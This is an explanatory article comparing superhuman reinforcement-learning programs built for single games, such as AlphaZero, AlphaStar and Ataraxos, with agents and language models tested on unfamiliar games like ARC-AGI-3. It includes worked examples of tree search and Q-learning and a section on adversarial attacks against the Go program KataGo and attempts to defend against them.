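# General reinforcement learning in unseen environments compared with superhuman play in single games

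## What is being compared: mastery of one game and competence in unfamiliar ones

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Games have long been its main test because they have clear rules, a score and human players to compare against. Between the early 1990s and 2019, programs matched or overtook the best human players at backgammon, chess, Go and several video games. Nearly all of these programs were built or trained for one game and were useless at any other. A second line of research has aimed at agents that can handle unfamiliar games and simulated worlds. Progress there was far slower until 2026, when the scores of general-purpose language models on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games, rose from under 1% to 100%, or close to it.

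Researchers in both areas use the same mathematics and describe their results in the same words, but "superhuman", "human-level" and "generalizes" have different meanings in each. Distinguishing these meanings requires some vocabulary.

### One small game

A player starts in the bottom left cell of a five-by-five grid and has to reach an exit in the top right. It can move north, south, east or west, but a move that would take it off the grid leaves it where it was. The player loses one point for every move and gains ten for reaching the exit, which ends the game. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, often uses grids like this as examples, and one is enough to introduce the basic terms.

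The *agent* is whatever picks the moves. Everything else, including the cells, the rule about edges, the exit and the points, is the *environment*. In their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, even if the agent knows exactly how it works. Someone can understand perfectly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it, and a chess program with every rule built in still has nearly everything to learn about playing well.

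The *state* is the situation at a given moment. In the grid it is the player's cell, but in general it must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the exit opened only after the player had visited some other cell, the state would have to include whether the player had visited it. An *action* is one move. A *reward* is the number the agent receives after each action. For chess the usual choice is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, since rewarding the agent for capturing pieces might teach it to capture them even when that loses the game.

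An *episode* is one complete play of the game, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards collected in it. The shortest route through the grid takes eight moves, for a return of 10 − 8 = 2. A player that takes twenty moves to reach the exit gets a return of −10. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to its next action, or to a probability for each action. "Go east until the edge, then north" is a perfect policy for this grid. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

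The goal of training is a policy with the highest possible expected return:

J(π) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ]

Here π is the policy, R₁ is the reward after the first action, n is the number of actions in the episode, and E is the average over any randomness in the policy's choices or the environment's responses. For tasks with no natural end, researchers usually shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step so that the sum stays finite.

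This formula has no term for practice, so two policies that play equally well get the same J(π), even if one took ten episodes to find and the other took ten billion.

### From one environment to a family of them

"Go east, then north" stops working when someone moves the exit to the top left corner. To study that kind of failure, researchers usually use a *contextual Markov decision process*, which describes a whole family of environments at once. "Markov decision process" is the textbook name for a single environment of the kind described above. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) organizes the field around the contextual version.

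The idea is to add a context c, which picks out the instance the agent will face. The context is set at the start of an episode and stays fixed until the end. It can be a random seed from which an algorithm builds a level, an entry in a numbered list, or a set of physical parameters. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a four-room grid similar to the running example, where the context consists of the agent's starting position and direction and the locations of the goal and doorways. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), the context sets quantities such as gravity and friction, while the reward function stays the same. The agent may or may not be able to see the context. A player with a view of the whole grid can see the walls and the exit, but a player that sees only the neighboring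 cells has to discover them.

In the version that Kirk and colleagues adopt, the context may change everything about the environment except the set of available actions. This restriction matters because a new game may come with new buttons. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for controlling heating and ventilation, includes a similar change in one test, where an agent trained with 33 controls must run a building with 36.

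With a family in hand, a researcher can train the agent on some contexts and test it on others, as is routine elsewhere in machine learning. Write J(π, C) for the expected return averaged over a set of contexts C. The *generalization gap* is then

gap = J(π, training contexts) − J(π, test contexts)

A small gap between training and test return is a good sign only if the test return is decent. An agent that moves at random plays equally badly everywhere, so its gap is about zero. The gap is also zero whenever the training and test contexts are the same. Kirk and colleagues point out that much of the field has worked this way, with research on Atari games typically evaluating a policy in the same environment it was trained in.

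How far the test contexts lie from the training contexts also matters. If an agent trains on grids between 5 and 15 cells wide, it has to interpolate on a grid 10 cells wide and extrapolate on one 40 cells wide. An intermediate case combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way, such as a small grid with many walls when all the small training grids had few walls and all the large ones had many. "Generalizes to unseen environments" could describe success in any of these cases.

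### Four degrees of novelty

A context can be anything from the position of one wall to the choice of a whole game, so "unseen" environments need to be ranked by how much they differ from the training environments.

In the case with the least novelty, the agent plays the same game again, as a chess program does. Most games soon reach a position the program has never seen, and a good policy must handle such positions, but the board, the pieces and the goal never change. Older work on reinforcement learning used "generalization" to mean this ability to handle new states within one fixed environment.

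The next case is a new level of a known game, where the walls and the exit have moved but the controls, rules and goal stay the same. Procgen, a suite of arcade games with computer-generated levels, is the standard benchmark for this.

A bigger step is a new game with stated rules. The grid now contains a blue cell and a red cell, and a card explains that blue adds ten points and red subtracts ten. People face this task whenever they learn a new board game from its rules. The closest benchmarks in the survey by Kirk and colleagues are a handful of environments that give the agent text alongside the picture. In one, a grid game called RTFM, the rewards, the starting positions and the way the world responds vary between instances.

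The last step takes the card away, so the player sees the blue cell and the red cell without being told what either does or what counts as winning. ARC-AGI-3 works like this. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that the agent receives a grid of colors and a set of legal actions, but no list of objects, rules or stated goal.

The boundaries are fuzzy. Some Atari games shipped with alternative modes that change how the game behaves, and such a mode could be classed as a new level or a new game. Taking away the card, though, changes the problem in a way the other steps do not. Suppose two games open on the same screen, but stepping on blue earns points and stepping on red loses them in one game, while the reverse is true in the other. A policy that looks only at the current screen has to treat both games alike, so no amount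 of training can make it right in both. A policy with memory can step on blue once, observe the result, and play every later level correctly. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about benchmark design. They note that where the reward varies between instances, the agent often needs some indication of the goal, or no single policy can solve them all. In a game with unstated rules, the agent has to find that indication itself.

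### "Superhuman" and "human-level"

A learning curve plots an agent's return against its experience with a game. The claim that a program such as AlphaZero is superhuman at chess refers to the far right of this curve, where the program beats the best players in the world after as much practice as its developers chose to give it. The amount of practice does not count against it. Even the standard protocol for Procgen, a benchmark designed to test generalization, allows 25 million steps of training.

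A claim of human-level play in an unfamiliar game concerns how well an agent plays when it has just met the game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper in which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test, adopts the researcher François Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The test therefore counts how many actions an agent needs to finish a level of a game that is new to it. The human standard also differs from the one used in Go, where programs had to beat professionals who had devoted their lives to the game. For each level, the ARC-AGI-3 standard is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, drawn from about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

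Mastery of one game does not imply competence in unfamiliar ones, or the reverse. An agent could learn slowly and end up unbeatable, or pick up any game in a few minutes and then level off at a mediocre standard. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 means that a system matched ordinary people on their first try, but it doesn't show how the system would do against someone who had practiced those games for a year. Nor does a victory at Go show how the program would do in its first hour with another game. Long practice can also produce discoveries that a test of first attempts cannot measure. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson et al., 2025) gives move 37, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, as an example of new knowledge "beyond human capabilities".

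A first-contact test limits only a player's experience with the game being tested. Language models take it after training on an enormous body of text and many other tasks, and people take it after decades of living among objects and playing games. ARC-AGI-3 does not adjust its scores for this earlier experience, and it does not count reasoning steps or calls to software tools as actions. How much prior experience a fair comparison should allow is one of the harder questions in the subject.

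### Doing well at once and getting better

An agent can succeed in a new environment in two ways. It may have learned habits in training that work there immediately, such as spotting the exit and taking the shortest path to it. Good performance without any further training in the new environment is called *zero-shot generalization*. Or the agent may start badly and improve, for example by bumping into an invisible wall, remembering the spot, and walking around it from then on. If the improvement comes from memory alone, while the network's weights stay fixed, it is called *in-context adaptation*. If the weights change, the agent is doing more training, and its later performance is no longer zero-shot.

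Authors disagree about where to draw the line between the first two. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* allows no adaptation period in a zero-shot test. Kirk and colleagues rule out extra training in the test environments and seeing data from them beforehand, but they score the agent over a full episode and let its policy have a memory. An agent that spends fifty moves exploring and the next fifty using what it found still counts as zero-shot under their definition. How much adaptation a "zero-shot" score includes therefore depends on episode length, which is worth checking before comparing scores.

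The choice of definition hardly matters for games with unstated rules because, as the example of the blue and red cells shows, a player can only gather evidence and then use it. Language models do this with text. According to ARC Prize, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3, it kept notes throughout each game, recording objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand. In the method of Zeng and colleagues, the model writes a computer program that describes how the game works and corrects it when its predictions are wrong. Neither method changes the model's weights.

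### The two lines of work, 1992 to 2026

TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing against itself, came close to the best human players in the early 1990s. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, using search and hand-built knowledge rather than learning. Between 2013 and 2015, DeepMind showed that a single learning algorithm could master dozens of Atari games, with a separate network trained for each. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaZero followed in 2017. By 2019, learning programs had defeated the world champions at the video game Dota 2 and reached the top rank in StarCraft II.

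Research on competence in unfamiliar environments has fewer famous milestones. In 2005, a yearly competition began for programs that receive a game's rules shortly before playing it. Chollet's first ARC puzzles and the Procgen benchmark both appeared in 2019, and a research version of NetHack, a long and intricate game, followed in 2020. In 2021 and 2023, DeepMind reported on agents trained across a vast range of generated tasks, and it found that the later agents could adapt to a new task about as quickly as people do. But in 2025 Güzel and colleagues judged that the field remained "far from generally capable agents", and in 2026 Taboga and colleagues observed that most strong results in control still came from training on a single target task.

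ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and the best verified score at its launch was 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists later scores of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on July 9, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on July 24, and 100% for GPT-6.2 on November 17. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness, the software that feeds a language model observations and keeps its memory. Inkling 2 Small, a smaller system from Thinking Machines, scored only 2.55% in November. The results of the ARC Prize contest, whose winning programs are open source and can run offline, came out on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best ARC-AGI-3 entry scored 72.56%.

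## How self-play and search produced superhuman play

Most of the programs that mastered a single game did so largely through self-play, playing against copies or earlier versions of themselves. In board games, developers combine self-play with search, in which the program examines possible continuations before each move. DeepMind's AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), has the simplest design of the famous examples. Its developers gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but no human games, opening book or table of piece values. They trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights.

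### Inside AlphaZero

The network receives a position as a stack of grids. In chess, there are 119 eight-by-eight grids. Each player has a separate grid for each type of piece, such as knights or pawns, in each of the last eight positions. A few more grids record castling rights and similar details. The network outputs p, a list of probabilities for the possible moves, and v, a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the final result for the player about to move.

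AlphaZero plays far better when it looks ahead using *Monte Carlo tree search* than when it simply plays the move with the highest probability. Each pass of the search starts at the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update the average value of every move along the line. During training, Silver and colleagues allowed 800 passes per move.

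On the way down, the search has to divide its effort between moves that have looked good so far and moves it has hardly examined. In each position s it picks the move a with the highest score under a rule called PUCT:

score(a) = Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value of the passes that went through move a, and P(s,a) is the probability the network gave that move. N(s,a) is the number of visits to the move, and the sum under the root is the total number of visits to all moves from s. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for a move with a high network probability and few visits, and it shrinks as visits to that move increase.

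Suppose there are three candidate moves, the search has made 25 visits so far, and c is 1. The square root is then 5.

| Move | Probability P | Visits N | Average value Q | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.5 × 5/16 = 0.16 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.3 × 5/9 = 0.17 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.2 × 5/3 = 0.33 | 0.43 |

The search picks B. Suppose it then finds a strong reply, and the network values the resulting position at −0.6 for the player choosing the move. B's average drops to (8 × 0.30 − 0.6)/9 = 0.20 and its score to 0.35. C now has the highest score, 0.44, so the search visits it next, even though its average is the lowest of the three.

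After the last pass, the program converts the visit counts into a new list of probabilities, π. If the search above stopped after its 26th visit, the counts would be 15, 9 and 2, and π would be 0.577, 0.346 and 0.077. AlphaZero plays the most visited move in a match, but in training it picks a move at random according to π. In training it also adds noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that self-play occasionally tries moves the network rates as poor.

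The program plays both sides to the end of the game, which gives a result z of +1, 0 or −1. Every position from the game then becomes a training example, with π and z as the targets. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error in the predicted result. If the network valued a position at 0.3 and the player went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.3)² = 1.69. The second term is lowest when the network's probabilities p equal the search probabilities π. In the example it is 0.94, and its minimum is 0.88. The last term discourages large weights, and its c is a different constant from the one in PUCT.

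Training therefore teaches the network to approximate in one step the answer that took the search 800 passes. The next search starts from better probabilities and values, so it finds better moves, which become the next targets. The network and the search could settle on a shared mistake if the results of finished games didn't provide a check. That check covers only the kinds of positions that come up in self-play.

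### From AlphaGo to MuZero

To build AlphaGo, DeepMind first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions, and then improved it through self-play. A second network estimated who would win. Both networks received hand-designed features of Go positions, and the search averaged the second network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game played to the end. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, nearly all the hand-designed features and the simulated games, and merged the two networks into one.

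It still relied on the symmetry of Go. A Go position means the same thing after a rotation or reflection, so DeepMind could turn each training position into eight. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in only one direction. AlphaZero did not use symmetry, and its settings were almost the same for chess, shogi and Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a program could be "general *and* strong". This is true only of the algorithm, because each network it trained played a single game.

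AlphaZero's search also depends on the rules, because it uses them to compute the position that follows each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a model to use in place of the rules. One part of its network turns the observation, such as an image of the board, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Another part takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third predicts move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. The search runs entirely on hidden states, which don't have to resemble a board as long as the predictions are accurate.

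MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman level in the three board games and set new records on Atari. It planned without the rules, but it still needed a simulator to apply them in the millions of games it learned from.

### Match results and what they cost

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1, and a later version beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in 2017. None of these games used a handicap. After three days of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

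Silver and colleagues used far more hardware for AlphaZero, generating its games on 5,000 of Google's TPU chips and training its networks on 64 newer ones. Training took nine hours and 44 million games for chess, 12 hours and 24 million games for shogi, and 34 hours and 21 million games for Go. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, so AlphaZero played as many chess games in training as about 240 such people would in their lifetimes.

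In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. In Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, which shows how much search its neural network made unnecessary.

Critics objected to the conditions of the chess match. Each side had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time for hard positions, and it had only one gigabyte of memory for storing its analysis. DeepMind answered with a longer match under more normal time limits, published in 2018, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. The general method no longer leads in chess, though. Stockfish's developers have since combined its specialized search with a neural network that evaluates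 positions, and Stockfish (2026) reports that the program consistently takes first place in engine championships.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In Dota 2 and StarCraft II, players act in real time, see only part of the map and make thousands of decisions per match, so searching through all possible continuations is infeasible. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar instead chose each action directly with a neural network that had a memory, and nearly all their skill came from training.

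OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five "heroes". It trained for ten months on about 45,000 years' worth of play. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none, and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. Only 17 of the game's 117 heroes were available in these matches, and OpenAI excluded several items that let one player control extra units. Hand-written scripts bought the team's equipment. The software read the state of the game through a programming interface rather than from the screen.

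Dota's publisher kept changing the game during those ten months, and OpenAI kept changing the network. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes "surgery", a procedure that part of the team developed to transfer trained weights to a modified network or game without restarting training. Even modest changes to the environment therefore required engineering work.

AlphaStar began by imitating human games of StarCraft II. DeepMind then trained it in a league, described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Simple self-play can cycle through the same strategies, because a program learning to beat its current strategy can forget how to beat an older one. To avoid this, the league's main agents tried to beat every opponent, while other agents looked only for weaknesses in the main agents. Training took 44 days, with 32 TPUs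 for each of 12 agents.

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster rank with all three StarCraft II races, above 99.8% of ranked human players. The best professionals could still be better, so its play should not be called superhuman. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) says the agent played "without any game restrictions", meaning that it played the full game, but DeepMind did restrict the agent itself. It saw the map through a movable camera, as people do, and DeepMind capped its rate of actions so that it could not win through inhuman speed.

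### When players hide information

A poker player who bets only with strong hands soon finds that everyone folds. Betting with a weak hand now and then fixes this, so the right way to play one hand depends on how the player would have played the others. A search like AlphaZero's can't account for this dependence because it values each position on its own.

Poker programs solved the problem with different mathematics. In *counterfactual regret minimization*, a program plays against itself repeatedly, keeps a tally of how much better each rejected action would have done (its "regret"), and shifts its probabilities toward the actions with the most regret. Such programs beat professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017 and at the six-player game in 2019. However, Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible two-card hands. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota,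 Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that the most successful methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, and become impractical when there is a lot of it.

Stratego has a lot of hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and the opponent learns a piece's rank only in battle. DeepMind's program DeepNash reached the top three on the Gravon gaming site, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), but the best humans remained ahead.

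Sokota and colleagues overtook them with a program called Ataraxos. Its main networks learn to place and move the pieces through self-play. Self-play in such games tends to cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the best reply to "always rock" is "always paper", the best reply to that is "always scissors", and so on. Ataraxos dampens these cycles by penalizing policies that become too predictable. The penalty is strong early in training, when the policy changes quickly, and weakens later as the changes get smaller. Another network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. During a match, the program samples likely arrangements from this network, plays out each candidate move under them, and shifts its probabilities toward the moves that did best.

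Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, whom Sokota and colleagues call the most decorated Stratego player of all time. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in the program, knew that it would not adapt to him, and earned $100 for each win. Training took 163 million games and cost a few thousand dollars, about 1/500 of the computing cost of DeepNash. Versions trained for other games beat top humans at a smaller form of Stratego and set records in the card games Hanabi and dou dizhu.

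Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, also used self-play to train an agent for an online strategy game with hidden information. Training took seven days on four GPUs, and the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### What the successes have in common

All of these programs had a fast, exact simulator, an unambiguous score, and opponents that improved along with the learner. They could easily repeat the game many times, and they were tested in the same environment they trained in.

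The rest of the training depends on the simulator. For Ataraxos, Sokota and colleagues wrote one designed to handle about 10 million moves per second, and Straka and colleagues report over 40 million frames per second on a single GPU. Speed lowers the cost of each game, and Ataraxos played tens of thousands of games for every dollar spent on training. Accuracy matters just as much, since a learner that plays millions of games will exploit any error that helps it win.

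A clear score lets the program learn from self-play without a human judge. OpenAI gave its Dota agents extra points for things like collecting gold, but it could always check whether those points helped by looking at who won. A player who wins or loses every game learns little from the results, as happens when beginners play only grandmasters. In self-play the opponent improves along with the learner and is always about as good, so the score stays informative.

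The last condition is easy to overlook because it holds automatically in board games, where the training and test contexts are the same.

This list is drawn from successes, so it cannot prove that every item is necessary. However, Sokota and colleagues describe the first item as a limit on their own method, which they recommend for problems where "fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". The last item has been tested in something close to an experiment.

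### Beating a superhuman Go program by playing badly

A Go player cannot control its opponent, so the opponent is part of the player's environment. A program trained only against itself therefore enters a slightly new environment whenever it faces someone who plays differently. This usually doesn't matter, but in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for an opponent against which it would.

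The attackers targeted KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, although the attackers had no access to the network's weights. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits, or search passes, per move. The attackers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

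The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups and then surrounding the ring. A group of stones is captured when it has no empty points next to it, and KataGo fails to save the ring in time. In one game on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was 91% at move 248, under 1% at move 250 and over 99% at move 254. KataGo lost the ring at move 273.

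Human experts can learn the technique and use it without a computer. Wang reports that the same adversary, with no further training, also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a player of amateur strength should never beat these programs.

Ordinary good play is much less effective against KataGo. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game match against it 2–1, which PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* described as a first. But Shin had help that the adversary did not need. He started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), which also reports that he had five hours per game while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

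### Attempts to repair the weakness

To counter the attack, KataGo's developer, David Wu, has since December 2022 started a small share of its training games from positions with rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against the improved versions and tested two further defenses. In the first, KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

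| Program under attack | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | new ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
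| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses helped. The new attack's win rate after the arms race fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo could search 4,096 positions per move. *Adversarial policies in Go* likewise shows the win rate against the December 2023 version dropping from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. But every defense failed against an adversary trained specifically to break it, and attacking often took little computing power. The adversary behind the 81% figure used less than 5% as much as its target.

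Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without rings. In it, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking one back. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but it worked less well than the ring attacks when KataGo searched more.

People who understand the ring trick can defend against every version of it, because the principle never changes. KataGo learned to handle the rings in its training data but still lost to rings that were larger or had a different group inside. The network had learned something narrower than the rule "count the empty points around the whole group", so the problem was not just a lack of examples.

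The reason is less clear. Because the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program only ever plays an opponent that chooses moves the same way it does. A later paper by Ju, Wu and colleagues, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, complicates this explanation. They trained networks on human games instead of self-play and had them play on from positions where a ring was already forming. A purely convolutional network still lost to the original adversary 70% of the time, while one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers lost only 24%, so architecture also seems to matter. However, they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, a test that earlier defenses failed.

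The weakness is now well known among professionals. Fortune (2017) quoted Ke Jie as saying that AlphaGo played "like the God of Go". In August 2026, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he told livestream viewers that people could now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be idiots, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo had he known the trick. Nobody can check his claim about AlphaGo, because the version he faced has long been retired.

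KataGo now uses networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a service that analyzes Go games, reports that they are significantly stronger and misread fewer complicated fights. This improves ordinary play, where KataGo was already strong. Testing whether the rings still work against the new networks would require another adversary trained to beat them.

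## One learning algorithm, trained separately on each game

Research on Atari video games has followed the same pattern as AlphaZero, but across more games. In 2020, a single learning algorithm passed a human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set, with no adjustments for individual games. It trained a separate agent on each game.

A *general algorithm* is a training procedure that produces good policies in many environments if it can practice in each. A *general agent* is one policy, with one set of weights, that plays well in many environments. The best-known Atari results concern general algorithms. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) describes the usual test as applying the same learning algorithm to as many games as possible, and adds that learning several games with the same agent is harder and has succeeded less often.

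The test uses the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets programs play games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The games include shooters, mazes, boxing and car racing. Their designers made them to entertain people, so AI researchers could not tailor the games to their own methods.

### How DQN learns from pixels

DQN, short for "deep Q-network", is the algorithm that made Atari a standard test. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues first tried it on seven games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), then extended it to 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015).

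DQN shrinks each screen to an 84-by-84 grayscale image and gives the network the last four images, since a single one doesn't show which way a ball is moving. For each available action a, the network outputs a number, Q(s,a), which estimates the return the agent will collect if it takes that action in situation s and plays as well as it can afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest number, except when it acts at random to explore. The share of random actions falls from 100% at the start of training to 10% after the first million frames.

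The agent could check an estimate by waiting for the game to end, but a game can last thousands of steps. DQN instead compares each estimate with one made a step later, when the agent knows slightly more. This is the *temporal-difference update*, shown here in its simplest form:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, which is 0.99 in DQN, makes later rewards count slightly less, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate was 2.0, the agent scored a point, and the best estimate in the new situation is 3.0. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97, and the error is 1.97. If α is 0.1, the estimate rises to about 2.2.

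Atari has far too many possible screens for a table of estimates, so DQN adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the squared error:

L(θ) = E[(r + γ · max Q(s′,a′; θ⁻) − Q(s,a; θ))²]

Training a network this way tends to be unstable, so Mnih and colleagues made two changes. The first deals with the order of the data. Successive frames are nearly identical, and the agent's current behavior determines what it sees. If it mostly moves left, nearly all its new data comes from the left side of the screen. DQN therefore keeps the most recent million frames in a *replay memory* and trains on random samples from it, which mixes old and new situations and lets the network learn from the same experience several times. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that disabling the memory badly hurt performance.

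The other change is to the target. Because s and s′ look alike, raising the estimate for one often raises it for the other, which raises the target, and so on. DQN therefore computes targets with a *target network*, an older copy of the network whose weights θ⁻ stay fixed between periodic refreshes. This slows the feedback without removing it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, found that rewarded moves are especially prone to this feedback. They showed that in an idealized case where the network keeps replaying one such move, the move's estimated value climbs toward r/(1 − γ). With a reward of 1 and DQN's discount factor, that limit is 100, even if the move is worth far less.

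DQN treats every positive reward as +1 and every negative reward as −1 during training. This lets the same settings work in games that award single points and games that award thousands at a time, but the agent can't distinguish large rewards from small ones.

DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out a wall of bricks, it learned to dig a tunnel through one side so the ball could destroy bricks from behind. DQN made almost no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long sequences of correct moves before any reward. DeepMind trained each agent on about 38 days of play, and the paper's methods section states that "A different network was trained on each game".

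### How to read a human-normalized score

A thousand points is a lot in some Atari games and very little in others, so researchers convert raw scores to a common scale:

human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play scores 0, and the human benchmark scores 1, or 100%. The benchmark comes from a professional tester who practiced each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each. It therefore measures competent play after brief practice, well short of expert players' records.

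In Skiing, a downhill race, scores are negative because slower runs lose more points. Random play scores −17,098.1 and the human benchmark is −4,336.9. An agent that scores −9,000 gets

(−9,000 + 17,098.1) / (−4,336.9 + 17,098.1) = 8,098.1 / 12,761.2 = 0.63

or 63%. The best possible score is −3,272, so even perfect play earns only 108%. In the shooter Beam Rider, by contrast, MuZero scored 27,469%. That one game adds about 480 percentage points to MuZero's average over 57 games.

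The median avoids this problem but creates another. With 57 games, it is simply the score on the 29th game when they are ranked, so an agent could learn nothing at all in the 28 games below it without changing the median. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, compared MuZero with their own agent in several ways:

| Measure over 57 games | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5,662% | 4,766% |
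| Median | 2,382% | 1,933% |
| 5th percentile | 0.03% | 117% |
| Mean with each score capped at 100% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Games above the human benchmark | 51 | 57 |

MuZero has the higher mean and median, even though it plays a few games no better than a random policy does.

### Agent57 and the last few games

The games that earlier agents had failed at were hard in different ways. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need hundreds of actions to find its first reward. Skiing penalizes missed gates only at the end of the run, when it is difficult to tell which actions caused the penalty.

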